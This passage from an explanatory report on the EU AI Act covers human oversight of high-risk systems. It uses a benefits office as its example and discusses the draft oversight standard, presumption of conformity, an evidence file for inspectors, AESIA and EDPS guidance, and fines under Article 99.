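| Disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition | Have staff practised each of these on the real screens? |
| Remote biometric identification | None, since the office does not use it |

The draft has a separate heading on testing for automation bias, although Article 14(4)(b) mentions only awareness of it. This seems to bring the draft closer to Laux and Ruschemeier's argument that awareness is not enough. The heading alone does not establish whether a provider would have to test real overseers or could rely on a paper assessment.

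None of the three categories of measure is prior approval. The closest heading, on preventing "unreviewed identification outputs", concerns biometric systems, so the contents do not show clearly where an approval step for benefit decisions would belong. The draft also has sections on measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, including one on limits to the remaining risk. The office should read these sections once the final text is out, because they may affect how much work its supplier can pass on to it.

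The comment period in Germany ended on 7 October 2026. Two weeks later the standard was still in development, according to the European Parliament's research service, and no later change in its status appears to be public. The next steps may be quicker than usual. According to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft covered by the exceptional procedure of CEN and CENELEC, its sister organisation for electrical standards, can skip the formal vote if the responses to the consultation are positive. The drafters would then address the comments in the next version. If this applies to the oversight standard, its first edition could contain weaknesses that commenters have already pointed out.

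The quality management standard gives a rough idea of the timing. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) reports that its consultation was about to begin in late October 2025 and that the finished text was out by the end of July 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced on 19 October that the EU's Official Journal had published the reference to it. At the same pace, the oversight standard would reach the Official Journal around August 2027, four months before the rules begin to apply to new Annex III systems, so a six-month delay would make it miss that date.

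### What presumption of conformity would add

A standard creates a presumption of conformity only once its reference is published in the Official Journal. According to the European Commission, this presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, which would have to show that a system built to the standard does not comply. Before publishing the reference, the Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the Act. An annex to the standard lists which clauses correspond to which legal requirements.

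Following the draft does not give a provider the presumption of conformity, though it may be sensible preparation. Providers will not have to use the finished standard either, since they can demonstrate compliance in other ways. The presumption covers the requirements for the system, such as Article 14, but not the deployer's duties under Article 26. It will not protect the benefits office if the office gives its caseworkers 36 seconds per file, even if the system it bought follows the standard perfectly.

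Because the presumption has such weight, it matters who writes the standards and how. In July 2025, a non-governmental organisation complained that the Commission was doing too little to make the process transparent, inclusive and accountable, even though private bodies write the standards. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, concluded that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully before approving them, but she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested several ways to do so.

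### The evidence file

The benefits office needs a file from which an inspector can reconstruct how oversight worked and whether it improved, because the inspector was not there when the decisions were made.

| Document | Who produces it | What an inspector should be able to find |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | Provider | The system's known weaknesses, and the oversight measures left to the office |
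| Technical documentation | Provider | Which oversight measures the provider considered necessary, and why |
| Assignments and training | Office | Who oversaw the system on a given day, with what authority and preparation |
| Test results | Provider and office | Detection and false-rejection rates for each kind of error, with the system version |
| Overrides with reasons | Office | What the system proposed, what the caseworker decided, and which document settled it |
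| Actions taken | Office | Which finding led to which change, who decided on it and when |

These documents are most convincing when later entries follow up on earlier ones. Suppose caseworkers catch only 7 of the 20 errors involving a disabled child in the March test. In April the supplier adds a list of household members to the screen, and in June caseworkers catch 16 of 20 new errors of the same kind. The March result is embarrassing by itself, but together the three entries are good evidence that the office finds and corrects weaknesses, and they are more believable than a file with only perfect results.

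For the assignments, the office can use the template in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which covers the task, the overseers and each step from monitoring to intervention. Its developers tried it in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring example, it showed that two people were formally responsible for oversight, so each might leave the work to the other. The template helps an office notice such problems when it documents oversight, but the trials did not measure whether it improves oversight in practice.

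The provider's part of the file may have gaps if its system contains a general-purpose model from another company. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* describes how such providers can struggle to get the technical information they need to demonstrate compliance, which makes oversight harder for the deployer. It also presents guiding questions for collecting evidence, based on Articles 9 to 15 and developed with a bank. A supplier that cannot answer these questions before the sale is unlikely to be able to answer an inspector's. Since the Act requires technical documentation mainly for the authorities, the office's contract should also guarantee access to the relevant test results.

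Two official documents, AESIA's guide of December 2025 and the EDPS's checklist of May 2026, can help to fill the file, but their approaches differ considerably.

| | AESIA's guide | EDPS's checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | EU institutions that automate decisions |
| Status | Not binding | Self-assessment, not a formal compliance check |
| Main content | Explanations of Article 14 and a list of 32 documents | Boxes to tick for working practices |
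| Deliberate errors | In test environments only | Regularly, if they do no harm |
| Indicators | None with a set threshold | Detection rate, override frequency and reaction time, without thresholds |

AESIA's list is more useful for dividing up the paperwork. It assigns 20 of the 32 documents to the provider, 11 to the deployer and one to both. Most are manuals, governance procedures and descriptions of requirements. The list includes manuals that describe the forced-error mode but no separate record of how the caseworkers performed in it. An organisation could therefore produce every document on the list without knowing how many errors its staff catch.

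The EDPS's guidance comes closer to measuring results, and it also recommends independent audits that cover the operators' role. But an organisation can follow this guidance on measuring its detection rate even if the rate is only 10 per cent. A benefits office could use AESIA's list of documents and the EDPS's measurements, but it would still have to set its own minimum detection rate, based on how much harm the undetected errors would do.

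### Who checks compliance, and what a breach can cost

Under Article 43, providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance, so nobody outside the provider has to approve the benefits system's oversight measures before it goes on sale. An independent body must assess biometric systems, however, unless the provider has applied harmonised standards or the common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place.

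Once a system is on the market, national market surveillance authorities can demand documents, investigate, and order the provider to correct or withdraw it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) has this role for the EU's own institutions. Anyone who believes an organisation has broken the Act, including an applicant who suspects that nobody read their file, can complain to the market surveillance authority. Data protection authorities separately enforce Article 22 of the GDPR.

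Under Article 99 of the AI Act, a provider whose high-risk system does not meet Article 14, or a deployer that breaches Article 26, can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of one billion euros, the maximum is 30 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two amounts applies, so a provider with a turnover of 20 million euros can be fined at most 600,000. Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, such as an evidence file altered to look better before an inspection, can cost up to 7.5 million euros or 1 per cent of turnover.

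The Act sets upper limits for fines. When setting a fine, authorities must consider how serious the breach was, whether it was intentional or negligent, and what the organisation did to reduce the harm. Records of tests and corrections can therefore help even an organisation whose oversight has failed.

The Act's chapter on penalties has applied since August 2025, but authorities cannot fine anyone for breaching Article 14 until that article applies. Fines under the GDPR are already possible. If caseworkers merely sign what the system proposes and no law authorises automated decisions, the breach of Article 22 of the GDPR can lead to a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover.

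The benefits office may be exempt from both kinds of fine, because each member state decides how far the fines apply to its public authorities. Its supplier has no such exemption. Even if exempt, the office would still have to correct wrong decisions and pay applicants what it owes them.
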